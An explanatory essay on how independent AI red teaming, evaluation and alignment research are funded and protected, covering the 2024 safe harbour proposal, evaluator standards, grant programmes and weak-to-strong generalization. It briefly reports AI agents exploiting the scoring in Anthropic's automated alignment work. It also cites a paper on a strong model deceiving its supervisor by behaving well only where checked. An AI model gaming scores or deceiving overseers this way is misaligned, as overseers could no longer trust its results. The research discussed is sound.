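OpenAI has not published a survey of the network's members, and their agreements make independent research difficult. The closest evidence comes from people doing similar work elsewhere. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China, including outsourced testers, company staff and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. The study found that organisations marginalised vulnerable red teamers and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unseen until after release. These were mostly young workers in one country, so their experience may differ greatly from that of a professor who advises OpenAI for a few hours. But the paper also cites earlier research by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, who found that AI developers often relegate domain experts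 to collecting data and give them little say in design, which is close to the concern about the network.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with a slightly larger sample of 22 practitioners who create or reuse red-teaming data. The interviewers prepared by reading participants' published papers and public descriptions of their datasets. They could not have done this for someone whose work was covered by a non-disclosure agreement, so studies like this may be most informative about the testers who are freest to discuss their work.

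Red teaming can also be distressing, because testers have to imagine abuse and then read what the model produces. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes such research as limited. Ahmad and colleagues consider the danger especially serious for members of marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. A network that seeks out under-represented people therefore faces a dilemma, because the testers best able to recognise an insult to their own group may also be the ones most hurt by it.

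Pendse et al. (2025) point out in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that non-disclosure agreements typically cover the flaws testers find but may not cover how the work made them feel. They propose a professional organisation, modelled partly on the American actors' union, that could bargain with companies for a minimum time to step out of the attacker's role and debrief. It could also hold conferences where red teamers compare methods, as far as their non-disclosure agreements allow. OpenAI's network already let members discuss general practices with one another, but an independent organisation would also let them negotiate with the company as a group.

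## The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

Credits and paid testing both require a company's approval. In March 2024, 23 researchers proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies instead protect anyone who tests a released model in good faith and follows published rules. They borrowed the term safe harbour from computer security, where some companies promise not to sue hackers who report flaws responsibly. They asked AI companies for two voluntary promises: a legal one not to sue such researchers, and a technical one not to suspend their accounts. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, they announced an open letter making the same request, which more than 350 people eventually signed.

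Most of the authors worked at universities, including MIT, Stanford and Princeton, and they drew on their experience of testing commercial models. They considered company access programmes a poor substitute for these protections because the programmes admitted too narrow a range of people, had too little funding and could favour researchers who shared the company's values.

### The risk of losing an account

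Usage policies forbid people to ask a chatbot for hate speech, even as a test, and a company can close the account of a researcher who does so. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi) and, most often, Midjourney (which makes an image generator). They kept most of the details private to protect the researchers, so others can't check how common the suspensions were or whether any were justified.

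The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

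A suspension can also stop work unrelated to the test that triggered it. Suppose a laboratory uses one account for five projects, and one of them, on self-harm, carries a 10 per cent chance of suspension. Keeping that project means an expected loss of 0.4 of a project among the other four (four times 10 per cent). A cautious supervisor might drop the self-harm project even if the company has never suspended anyone in the laboratory.

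### Safer topics and useful contacts

Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers had an incentive to work on less important risks to avoid trouble. Someone might test whether a model produces offensive text but not offensive images, which are more shocking, or choose a mild attack over a dangerous one. Many researchers also waited for someone else to go first, then did only what that person had done without getting into trouble. If the first few studies of a model all test its text, later researchers may also test only text because they know it is safe to do so.

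Fear also affected what researchers shared. Some were unsure what they could publish and showed their results only to a few close contacts, which made the work harder to repeat. A newcomer outside that group wouldn't know which methods had already worked, or which had led to someone losing an account.

The paper also reports a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped researchers get into its programmes, while people without connections might never hear back. It partly attributes this to a backlog of applications and too few staff to read them. Anthropic has an internal approval route for researchers who already work with one of its employees, which is firmer evidence that contacts matter.

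These observations all come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They did not conduct a survey, and they gave no count of how many people had reported each problem. They acknowledged that their sample was skewed, because it included people who had chosen to do safety research and missed those deterred by the legal risk. The deterrent effect could therefore be larger than they thought. But they were arguing for a remedy, and at least one of them had a personal grievance, so they may have paid more attention to the bad experiences.

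Researchers' choice of models provides some indirect support. Longpre and colleagues found that most red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama 2 and on OpenAI's models. Researchers could download Llama 2 and attack it on their own computers without risking the closure of an account. But OpenAI's models were also popular, even though the company's rules forbade much of this work. They were powerful, widely used and easy to reach through an API, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Convenience and the number of people at risk therefore mattered to researchers, as well as the fear of losing an account.

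### Company policies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies. The table shows some of their findings as of early 2024. The models it covers are all now long out of date.

| Company and model | Researcher access programme | Legal safe harbour | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users reasons | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
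| Google, Gemini | No | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Partial | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere, Command | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |

The four companies marked "partial" for a legal safe harbour offered different protections. Anthropic and Meta protected research on traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed people to attack its models if they reported any forbidden output immediately, but it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI came closest to the proposal, although the authors found the scope of its protection ambiguous. They had emailed the company to ask how its usage policy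 applied to researchers and received no reply.

### The promise not to sue

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would first publish a disclosure policy covering which systems researchers may test and how to report flaws. Researchers would test only those systems, without disrupting them or deliberately opening anyone else's data. They would report any flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the company time to fix it.

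In return, the company would waive any terms of service that forbade the research and give up claims under two American laws. It would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation. It would also agree not to use Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets companies sue people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

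The proposal's most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. A researcher who had followed the rules could defend the work in court, whether or not the company liked the results. The rules would also have restricted academics much less than OpenAI's red-teaming agreements, since a 90-day wait delays a paper, whereas indefinite confidentiality may prevent its publication.

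A company can waive only its own legal claims, so its promise would not protect researchers from prosecution. This matters most for research on image generators, because in some countries it is a crime to create certain images, even as a test. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their own. The United States Department of Justice had set a precedent in 2022 with a policy against charging people for good-faith security research.

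Lawsuits were probably a more remote danger than suspensions. The proposal's examples of legal threats come mainly from computer security and social media. Security researchers sought and won an exemption from Section 1201 because of the copyright risk, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University that published the authors' summary of the proposal. The closest example from AI is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, which alleged that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. A large newspaper can afford to answer that accusation, but the risk of facing a similar one may deter a doctoral student from this kind of research.

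### The promise not to suspend accounts

A promise not to sue does little to help a researcher if an automatic filter has closed their account. Under the technical safe harbour, companies would therefore commit to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and never to limit research because it might harm their interests. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways companies could do this.

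The first was to let trusted universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers. Each partner organisation would receive its own API keys, the codes that identify a user's software to the company. It could approve researchers without asking the company about each one, but it would be responsible for any misuse traced to its keys. The authors proposed a trial through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American public programme to which companies already donated credits. They recognised that a company could undermine the scheme by choosing very few partners or excluding its critics, so they wanted the public programme to help choose the partners.

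The second was a transparent appeals process. The company would keep control of access but publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons, ideally with an independent reviewer. An appendix sketched how this might work for researchers who registered their plans in advance. The linguist comparing jailbreaks in Hindi and English, for example, would register the project, its dates, the API key and the forbidden subjects the prompts would touch. If a filter flagged the account, the company would look up the registration and check that the linguist belonged to a recognised research institution, that the violations matched the plan, and that the linguist had kept to the disclosure rules. If the company still had concerns, it could suspend the account and contact the linguist's supervisor. The linguist could then appeal, with a decision due in perhaps 30 days.

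This would help the linguist, but Southen might well have failed the first check because he was an artist, as might many other people outside institutions, whom OpenAI's credit programme also excludes. Partner organisations might be cautious too. A university held responsible for misuse could reject the most alarming projects to protect its keys, and its researchers would again choose safer topics, this time to please their own administrators.

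Under the proposal, companies could not veto the questions that qualifying researchers chose to study. These researchers could decide for themselves what counted as harm and how to measure it, which few newcomers to company programmes can do. They would still have to pay for API calls, because a safe harbour would not include credits.

### Misuse and the cost of vetting

Companies can object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and that a request for help with a weapon looks the same whoever sends it. Checking thousands of people would also take a lot of staff time. Companies worry about their intellectual property as well, and the more outsiders they admit, the harder it is to make sure everyone follows the disclosure rules.

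Longpre and colleagues replied that a legal safe harbour depends on people's conduct, so a criminal would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose its protection when a court examined the case. They also pointed out that strict terms deter honest people most, leaving them less able to study the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Partner organisations would reduce the cost by doing much of the checking in exchange for a chance to take part.

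The reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can wait until the facts are known. It is weaker for accounts, because the company has to decide within minutes or hours whether to keep answering. If a model gives dangerous biological instructions to someone posing as a researcher, a later investigation cannot take them back. Advance registration reduces this risk but brings back some of the vetting that the companies wanted to avoid, and delegation moves that work to universities without removing it. The paper acknowledges that its proposal needs fuller engagement with counterarguments and more empirical study of the trade-offs.

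One compromise would be to protect most research automatically and require stricter checks for a few subjects, such as biological weapons. The case for a broad exemption is strongest for research that would be of little use to a criminal, such as studies of stereotypes or bad medical advice.

### The social media precedent

Longpre and colleagues modelled their proposal on one that the Knight First Amendment Institute made for social media in 2022. Researchers studying social media platforms had reported closed accounts, cease-and-desist letters and a general fear of being sued. In 2021, for example, Facebook shut out the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied political advertising. The paper also cites a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue. This is more direct evidence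 that legal fears change research agendas than any the paper has from AI.

Platforms also ran approved collaborations, such as Social Science One, which began in 2018. Outside academics helped choose the projects, but Facebook supplied the data, and the academics couldn't check whether the data were complete. The data came late, and in 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out many of its American users.

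Longpre and colleagues were more hopeful about a later project on the 2020 American election, in which the University of Michigan acted as a trusted intermediary for Meta's data, and they cited it as a model for delegated approval. But Meta had to approve every experimental design in that project. An intermediary can make access fairer without giving researchers control of their questions, so an AI company's partners would need explicit authority over both access and what researchers study.

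The comparison with AI is imperfect. AI companies have more control over what outsiders can see, since most leading models require an account and replies are visible only to the user and the company, whereas many social media posts are public. But AI researchers can produce their own evidence by writing prompts, while scholars of social media often need records about other people, so privacy is a weaker excuse for refusing AI researchers. The danger of the material is a stronger excuse, because a successful jailbreak may create harmful instructions that did not exist before.

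A safe harbour would also do little for research on how people use chatbots, because it would mainly free people to study how models behave. A sociologist who wants to know how pupils rely on chatbots needs interviews or the companies' usage records, not permission to send forbidden prompts.

### What changed by late 2026

The clearest result came in late January 2024, before the letter was public, when OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper. The new wording seemed to cover a university team testing for jailbreaks, but the word "academic" made it less certain that an artist or a journalist would be covered.

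That October, Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers held a workshop with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI testing. Many speakers repeated the call for legal protection, and several wanted the AI field to adopt computer security's reporting practices. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) summarises the arguments. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argued that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software, and that the two fields need a common vocabulary. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, said that auditors lack protection against retaliation. Reporting and protection are linked because a researcher who reports a jailbreak also admits to breaking the usage policy.

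Company terms have changed less than the authors hoped. OpenAI now lets users appeal a warning or suspension, but Anthropic still does not exempt recipients of its research credits from its usage policy. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists lost access and legal threats among the risks of probing a model, but it relies on the 2024 paper for this, so it isn't new evidence that companies punish researchers as often as they did then.

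Much of the later effort has gone into standards for professional evaluators. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including RAND, METR (a nonprofit that tests frontier models) and a group at Princeton, and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. Under AEF-1, the company that makes a system must not control its evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

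Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds serious gaps in the standard. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they left recently or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but a reader who relied on that checklist answer would have missed them.

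He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence of future access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks for leniency. For public models, a safe harbour would weaken that pressure, because an evaluator who followed the rules could keep testing without an invitation.

By September 2026 the debate had moved to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that their agreements with companies include "legal protections and safe harbor". That would protect a few evaluators a company has already accepted, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect people the company didn't know. Even the accepted evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on and face a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess, according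 to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to protect embedded evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits. It also calls for funding arrangements that let evaluators publish unflattering results without fear of losing their income, a risk the two promises of 2024 did not address. The signatories, who include Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, want embedding to complement, not replace, "broader forms of access for independent researchers".

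## Grants chosen by OpenAI and grants chosen by a public body

A safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits and suspensions but wouldn't pay their salaries. Grants can, and the larger ones support a small team for a year or more. OpenAI funded and ran the Superalignment Fast Grants of December 2023. In February 2026 it contributed to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, had set up the year before.

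### Fifty grants from 2,700 proposals

The Fast Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and were open to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI's three main research directions were weak-to-strong generalization (how a strong model behaves after learning from a weaker supervisor), interpretability and scalable oversight. It also mentioned honesty, adversarial robustness, ways of testing models, and whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer. Applicants could propose other topics if the work helped make superhuman AI safe, a condition that research on bias in today's hiring software would have had difficulty meeting.

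Northwestern University's notice *OpenAI–Superalignment Fast Grants* gave the deadline as 18 February 2024, about nine weeks after the announcement. OpenAI promised a simple application and an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Most researchers would welcome the speed, but a nine-week window favours people who already have a project in mind over those who must first learn the field.

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9 per cent, according to UVA Engineering's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant*. If it spent the whole $10 million, the average grant was $200,000. The total was large for the field, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work (and of Transformer), spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

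It isn't clear how much of the $10 million came from OpenAI. A commenter on a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, claimed without citing a source that at least half came from Eric Schmidt's side. If so, OpenAI gained considerable influence over the field with someone else's money.

Yu Meng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, received $200,000 to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data, and to compare training data made by people with data made by AI. This is close to weak-to-strong generalization, but computer scientists had studied unreliable labels for years before OpenAI took an interest, so researchers from that field could apply without changing their methods much. The grants may therefore have partly selected existing research and partly redirected it, changing the purpose of some people's work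 more than their daily tasks.

Another grant supports Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student at Oxford who works on interpretability. *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, describes his research agenda as the core of the proposal, which suggests that OpenAI chose an agenda he already had. He may have shaped it with the application in mind, though, and a grant that pays for a doctorate can determine someone's speciality for a long time. Oxford announced the award in November 2024, six months after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, so in this case at least, the funding continued after the team was gone. Both universities' announcements describe planned research rather than results.

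The 2,650 unsuccessful proposals may matter as much as the 50 successful ones. If each took one person a week, the rejected applicants spent about 51 person-years thinking about superhuman AI. Some presumably dropped the idea when they didn't get the grant. Others would have had a worked-out project and perhaps a new collaborator, and might have continued with other funding.

### How a weak model trains a strong one

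Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which reply is better, and this works only while people can tell. It is hard to study what happens when they can't, because checking the outcome requires the judgement they lack. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by studying an analogous case, in which a small model took the place of the person.

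The team at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task. This model then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and the team fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct answers, which gave an upper limit on its performance.

The large model might simply have learned to copy the mistakes. But it had already picked up a great deal from its original training, so perhaps the labels only needed to indicate which task to perform. Weak-to-strong generalization is the name for what happens when the student does better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured it as the share of the performance gap recovered:

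share recovered = (result − weak score) ÷ (ceiling − weak score)

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the share is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A student that only matches the weak model gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. The share doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so scores of 85, 87.5 and 90 also give 0.5, even though the student improves on the weak model by only 2.5 points.

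The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margins varied widely.

| Task | Share recovered with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own predictions |
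| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each a bit larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the data without the labels |

Burns and colleagues added a second training aim that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. The most striking gain came on the language questions, where the median share recovered rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The second aim didn't help everywhere, and it made results slightly worse for smaller students.

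The third task is the closest to how companies align chatbots, and it gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work badly for superhuman models without further research. OpenAI therefore published evidence against relying on one of its own main methods.

They also pointed out two ways in which the experiment may be too easy. A future model will probably know human behaviour very well, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. And GPT-4 had learned from text in which people did these tasks competently, but such examples may not exist for superhuman tasks. The measure can compare methods on today's tasks, but its ceiling requires correct answers, so nobody could calculate it for a task whose answers people can't check.

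### The paper, the code and the money

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI released the paper, free code for repeating the experiments and the call for grant applications. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) presented the code and the grants together as ways to "kickstart more research in this area". A later rise in papers on the topic can't by itself show which of the three caused it.

The order of events gives a little evidence about the grants' effect. Sang, Wang and colleagues described *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) as a follow-up to OpenAI's work. They tried to improve the supervision by combining several weak models, and tested the idea on science questions. Their paper dates from February 2024, the month grant applications closed. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites another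 paper from the same month, on models that process images. OpenAI could hardly have paid for either. The hope of a grant may have encouraged some early work, since a finished paper strengthens an application, but OpenAI's publication and code were enough for people to start.

Outside work also continued after OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. That June, *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raised the possibility that a strong model could deceive its weak supervisor by behaving well only where the supervisor can check. In December, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) examined which data make the effect possible. It found that examples help when they contain both an easy pattern that the weak model knows and a harder one that only the strong model can learn. It also cited three theoretical accounts published that year by other researchers. *An Active-Bottleneck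 Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) came out in September 2026, more than a year after a one-year fellowship from 2024 would have ended.

Some of this later research is far from the original worry. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves results about the features that a simplified network learns in its first layer, and leaves the second layer and transformers (the kind of network behind chatbots) for future work. Another 2026 paper is titled *Weak-to-strong generalization is nearly inevitable (in linear models)*. If the effect really is nearly inevitable in simple systems, finding it gives little reassurance that a superhuman system would do what people intended. Researchers still study the topic, but partly as a problem in the mathematics of learning, which would interest some theorists even if they had no opinion about superintelligence.

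The topic was also unusually easy to take up. Burns and colleagues noted that researchers could study it with any pair of models, without needing the most expensive ones or human participants. Each experiment produced a single score, and the topic resembled problems that many computer scientists already knew. A theorist could start without a grant. The only task that outsiders couldn't repeat exactly was predicting people's preferences, because OpenAI used private data for it. OpenAI's methods also did worst on that task.

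The paper and the code probably influenced research on weak-to-strong generalization more than the money did. Money may matter more in interpretability, where a project like Venhoff's takes years of a student's time and the student needs a stipend as well as free code. OpenAI, which alone has the list of applicants, could investigate this by comparing those it only just funded with those it only just rejected. The two groups should have been similar in ability and interests, so a large difference in what they studied two years later would be good evidence that the money changed their plans.

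OpenAI also considered offering more than $2 million in prizes, which Collin Burns mentioned when he previewed the paper in a talk that the nonprofit FAR.AI posted as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. OpenAI later moved this money into the Fast Grants. The setting suggests that the prizes were for progress on the paper's own problem. If so, they would have directed researchers towards that problem more strongly than grants that also covered interpretability and honesty.

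Anthropic, a competitor, has since used the same measure. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on the problem with small open models and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Claude agents then worked for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000, less than a tenth of the average Fast Grant. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement did not carry over to a production model. Anthropic also found that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in ways it hadn't foreseen, and it now considers designing good tests the main bottleneck. If agents can cheaply improve any score they are given, the people who define the scores will have even more influence over the research.

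### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened its fund on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. By February 2026, according to news reports and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Roughly 7 per cent of applications succeeded, almost four times the rate for the Fast Grants. The average award was about £450,000, around three times the Fast Grants average.

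The money went to fewer places than the call reached. The 60 projects are spread across eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

OpenAI had organised its list by problem, so a mathematician first had to learn what scalable oversight was. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* starts with two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It then arranges more detailed questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical, so an economist can see at once what economics might contribute. The institute suggests that readers go straight to their own field.

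The recipients reflect this. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI, and study what happens when a system deliberately forgets things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* also lists Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and the statistician John Duchi. OpenAI's 2023 list allowed other topics, so it was open to such researchers, but it was less clearly aimed at them.

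Bergemann and Morris look like the clearest candidates for steering in either programme, because the fund applies methods from their field to another field's problem. They keep their own methods, which newcomers to company programmes often can't. But not every recipient was new to alignment. Open Philanthropy had already listed Ganguli as a recipient of its alignment funding, for interpretability. Silverstein had helped to develop the training method before the award, so that grant pays to test an existing idea at a larger scale.

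In its grants website listing for *The Alignment Project*, the government welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, but the detailed rules made funding harder to get for people new to research. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence of successful work in the field. Doctoral students couldn't lead a project unless their university employed them, and grants didn't cover training. Venhoff's agenda could also have formed the core of a proposal here, but one of his supervisors would have had to lead it. The Fast Grants, by contrast, set aside fellowships for graduate students.

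Payments normally came monthly in arrears, after reports on progress. A new nonprofit with two employees may not be able to wait a month for its money, though a university easily can. UK AISI said it might pay early in exceptional cases.

The institute had its best chance to influence the research between the two rounds of selection. Each shortlisted applicant spent about three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who commented on the project's scope, methods and budget. The sponsors didn't sit on the final panel, which was a sensible precaution against favouritism. But applicants still had a strong reason to accept their suggestions, with several hundred thousand pounds at stake and 60 of the 101 shortlisted projects winning funding. The advice may well have improved the projects. UK AISI has the first and final versions of each proposal, and comparing them would show whether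 the advice mainly made projects more practical or also moved them towards the institute's interests.

When UK AISI announced the 60 projects, it promised a second round for the summer of 2026. In *The Alignment Project*, it now says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The alternatives listed in UK AISI's *Grants* are smaller or already closed. The Challenge Fund, for example, offers up to £200,000 and concentrates on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse. This is awkward for the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants, because the institute had told them they could revise their proposals and try again. A fund that attracts newcomers once and then stops may have little lasting effect on what they study.

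### OpenAI's claim about selection

OpenAI gave its money to a fund that was already running. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says its contribution does not "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of approved projects that can go ahead.

Applicants had to submit their first proposals by 10 September 2025, and OpenAI didn't publicly join the coalition until the following February, so few of them can have chosen a topic to please OpenAI. Anthropic was listed as a funder from the start, however, so the same argument doesn't apply to companies in general.

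According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" in the final assessment. A company in the coalition could therefore have favoured some projects over others. OpenAI denies having influenced the process, and nothing contradicts its denial. The fund could settle the matter by publishing the scores and which funder paid for each project.

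Even money with no conditions affects which projects happen. Suppose the panel had ranked the projects and had enough money for the top 48. At the average award, OpenAI's £5.6 million would fund about 12 more. The ranking would stay the same, but the mix of topics would change if those 12 covered different topics from the first 48. This could easily be an improvement, since panels often prefer conventional proposals and the extra money might fund some of the more unusual ones.

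OpenAI's biggest choice was which fund to support. It gave $7.5 million to one for research on misaligned AI, when it could have chosen one for research on bias, privacy or the effect of chatbots on schools. After that, it had little need to choose individual projects. The hope of another grant of that size could also influence the fund, just as the hope of future access can influence an evaluator.

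OpenAI considers companies well placed for research that requires the most capable models and a lot of computing, and wants independent researchers to pursue theoretical and speculative ideas that may not fit any company's plans. It reasonably argues that the dominant methods may fail and that the field would then need people who hadn't relied on them. But this division also suits OpenAI, because outsiders who work on theory are less likely to need access to its newest models or to find fault with them. Universities lack access partly because the companies don't give it, so their supposed strength in theory results partly from the companies' own decisions.

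### A public body's view of the problem

The people who run a fund can choose its projects independently and still see the subject much as the companies do. UK AISI limits its fund to work on reducing "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", and OpenAI announced its grant in almost the same words. The institute recommends lists of research ideas by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. It asks applicants to consider how their work meets the needs of industry or regulators. Its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has priority access to leading models.

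The fund's advisers come mostly from universities, but some have other ties. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, one of the groups whose lists the institute recommends. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the 60 grants. UK AISI asks the advisers to guide the fund's direction, which isn't the same as choosing recipients, and says it considers conflicts of interest when reviewing applications. These ties don't show that anyone acted improperly. The field is small, and a fund that excluded everyone with such ties would lose much of its expertise.

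LawZero's project is also good evidence that the fund doesn't simply serve the companies. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so the checker should not pursue goals of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. If Scientist AI worked well, it would strengthen the case against those agents, which are the companies' most valuable products.

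Agreement between companies and a public body doesn't prove that one persuaded the other, either. Bengio has spent his career at a university and worries about misaligned AI as much as anyone at OpenAI. But wherever the shared view came from, it has the same effect on other subjects. UK AISI accepts projects on data privacy only if they have a link to AI safety and security. It welcomes non-technical work that fits its priorities, but these concern how to control powerful systems. A sociologist who doubts that anyone should build such systems would find it hard to write a relevant proposal. The government's choice of projects gives a real opportunity to economists and mathematicians, but much less of one to people who disagree with its view of the problem.

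### The companies' joint fund

The AI Safety Fund falls between these two arrangements. It began in late 2023 with over $10 million from several philanthropists and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over.

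The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content (such as AI-generated images). The nonprofit Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that secretly pursue their own goals. Morgan State University is comparing how well people handle cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Most of the projects measure or detect specific dangers, which helps a company decide whether it can release a model. The University of Toronto is studying how punishment might regulate groups of AI agents, which is a more unusual topic.

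OpenAI has helped fund all three programmes, and so has Eric Schmidt, personally or through Schmidt Sciences. A researcher who doesn't share these funders' view of which risks matter therefore gains less from having three places to apply than if the programmes had separate funders.

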